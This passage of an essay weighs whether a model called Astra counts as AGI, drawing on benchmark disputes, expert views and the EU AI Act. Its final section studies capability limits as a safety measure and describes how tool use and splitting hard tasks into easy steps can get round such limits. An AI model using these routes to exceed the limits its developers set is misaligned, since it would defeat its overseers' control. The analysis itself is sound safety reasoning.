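The test closest to the charter's definition is probably GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. As EconoTimes noted in October 2026, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves open whether the model meets that definition. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman's practical argument was that the same system can solve hard scientific problems and do ordinary office work, using the software that people use. This argument from breadth would be stronger with evidence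 of how often Astra fails at the ordinary work.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but declined to call it AGI, and had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers also complained that Astra's 99.9% score relied on a harness rival developers can't use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July, during the argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its API customers, if it reports the settings and the cost. By that standard, the 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra with OpenAI's tools.

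The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, was impressed by Astra but not persuaded that it was AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robustly it can model new situations. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do better where answers are easy to check. He calls this view very tentative, and he had not tested the model before its release.

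Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had written with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. This score is much lower than any of the averages above, but it also depends on a list that two people chose.

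Newer models have not settled the argument. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on One Useful Thing by the business professor Ethan Mollick, requires AGI to match most human experts in most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick had the model write six games for a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, and plan a business based on the public agendas of 201 local governments. He calls it "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also says its unevenness is no longer about simple errors. If that is right, failures on easy tasks are becoming rarer, but a few demonstrations by one user can't establish how rare they are.

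Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that rising benchmark scores reflect similar progress in real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's time horizons suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers. If so, no rule for combining benchmark scores can correct this bias.

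### Generality in European law

Some of the rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act includes no method for measuring generality, but according to its preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as significantly general.

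Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines exclude models that pass this test but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

This approach is practical because a developer can estimate training compute before anyone has agreed on a set of tests. But compute is a poor measure of generality in the technical sense, since the even and uneven systems could have used the same amount. A simple assistant that never fails easy tasks might have used too little compute to qualify, even though its generality is perfect. This may not matter to legislators, whose definition also requires competence and who have more reason to worry about large models than about weak ones.

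### Keeping a system general but limited

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention only briefly that limiting a general system's resources, and therefore its capability, could make it safer. Their account of predictability supports this idea. If a system solves every task up to a known difficulty and none beyond it, developers can set that limit below the difficulty of the tasks they consider dangerous. A less general system of the same capability would be harder to control, because it might succeed at some of those tasks.

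Limiting a resource may not lower capability predictably. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, its ARC-AGI-3 score fell from 62.7% at the highest setting to 17.5% at "low", but rose to 35.2% at "none". The run at "none" also cost nearly twice as much as the one at the highest setting, so the restriction didn't reduce total resource use. In the Provider Adapter, the score at "none" was still 96.7%, so a developer could not have relied on this setting to keep Astra weak.

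Users can also add resources that the developer left out. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could run its own code and wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for the games. A limit on the model alone would not restrict what it could do with such tools.

High generality could make a limit on a system's capability easier to get around, because people can split many hard tasks into easy steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will almost never complete a thousand steps in a row, but at 99.9% per step it will complete all thousand 37% of the time. A general system is predictable because it is reliable on easy tasks, and that reliability also makes it more useful for long chains of them. To keep such a system weak, a developer would have to limit the number of steps and copies as well as the difficulty of each step.

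Some harmful tasks, such as writing a threatening message, are easy, so a limit on task difficulty wouldn't prevent them. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and say that both affect its safety. Capability and generality describe only what it can do. A low limit could still reduce the damage from a system with bad tendencies if the worst things it might do are hard.
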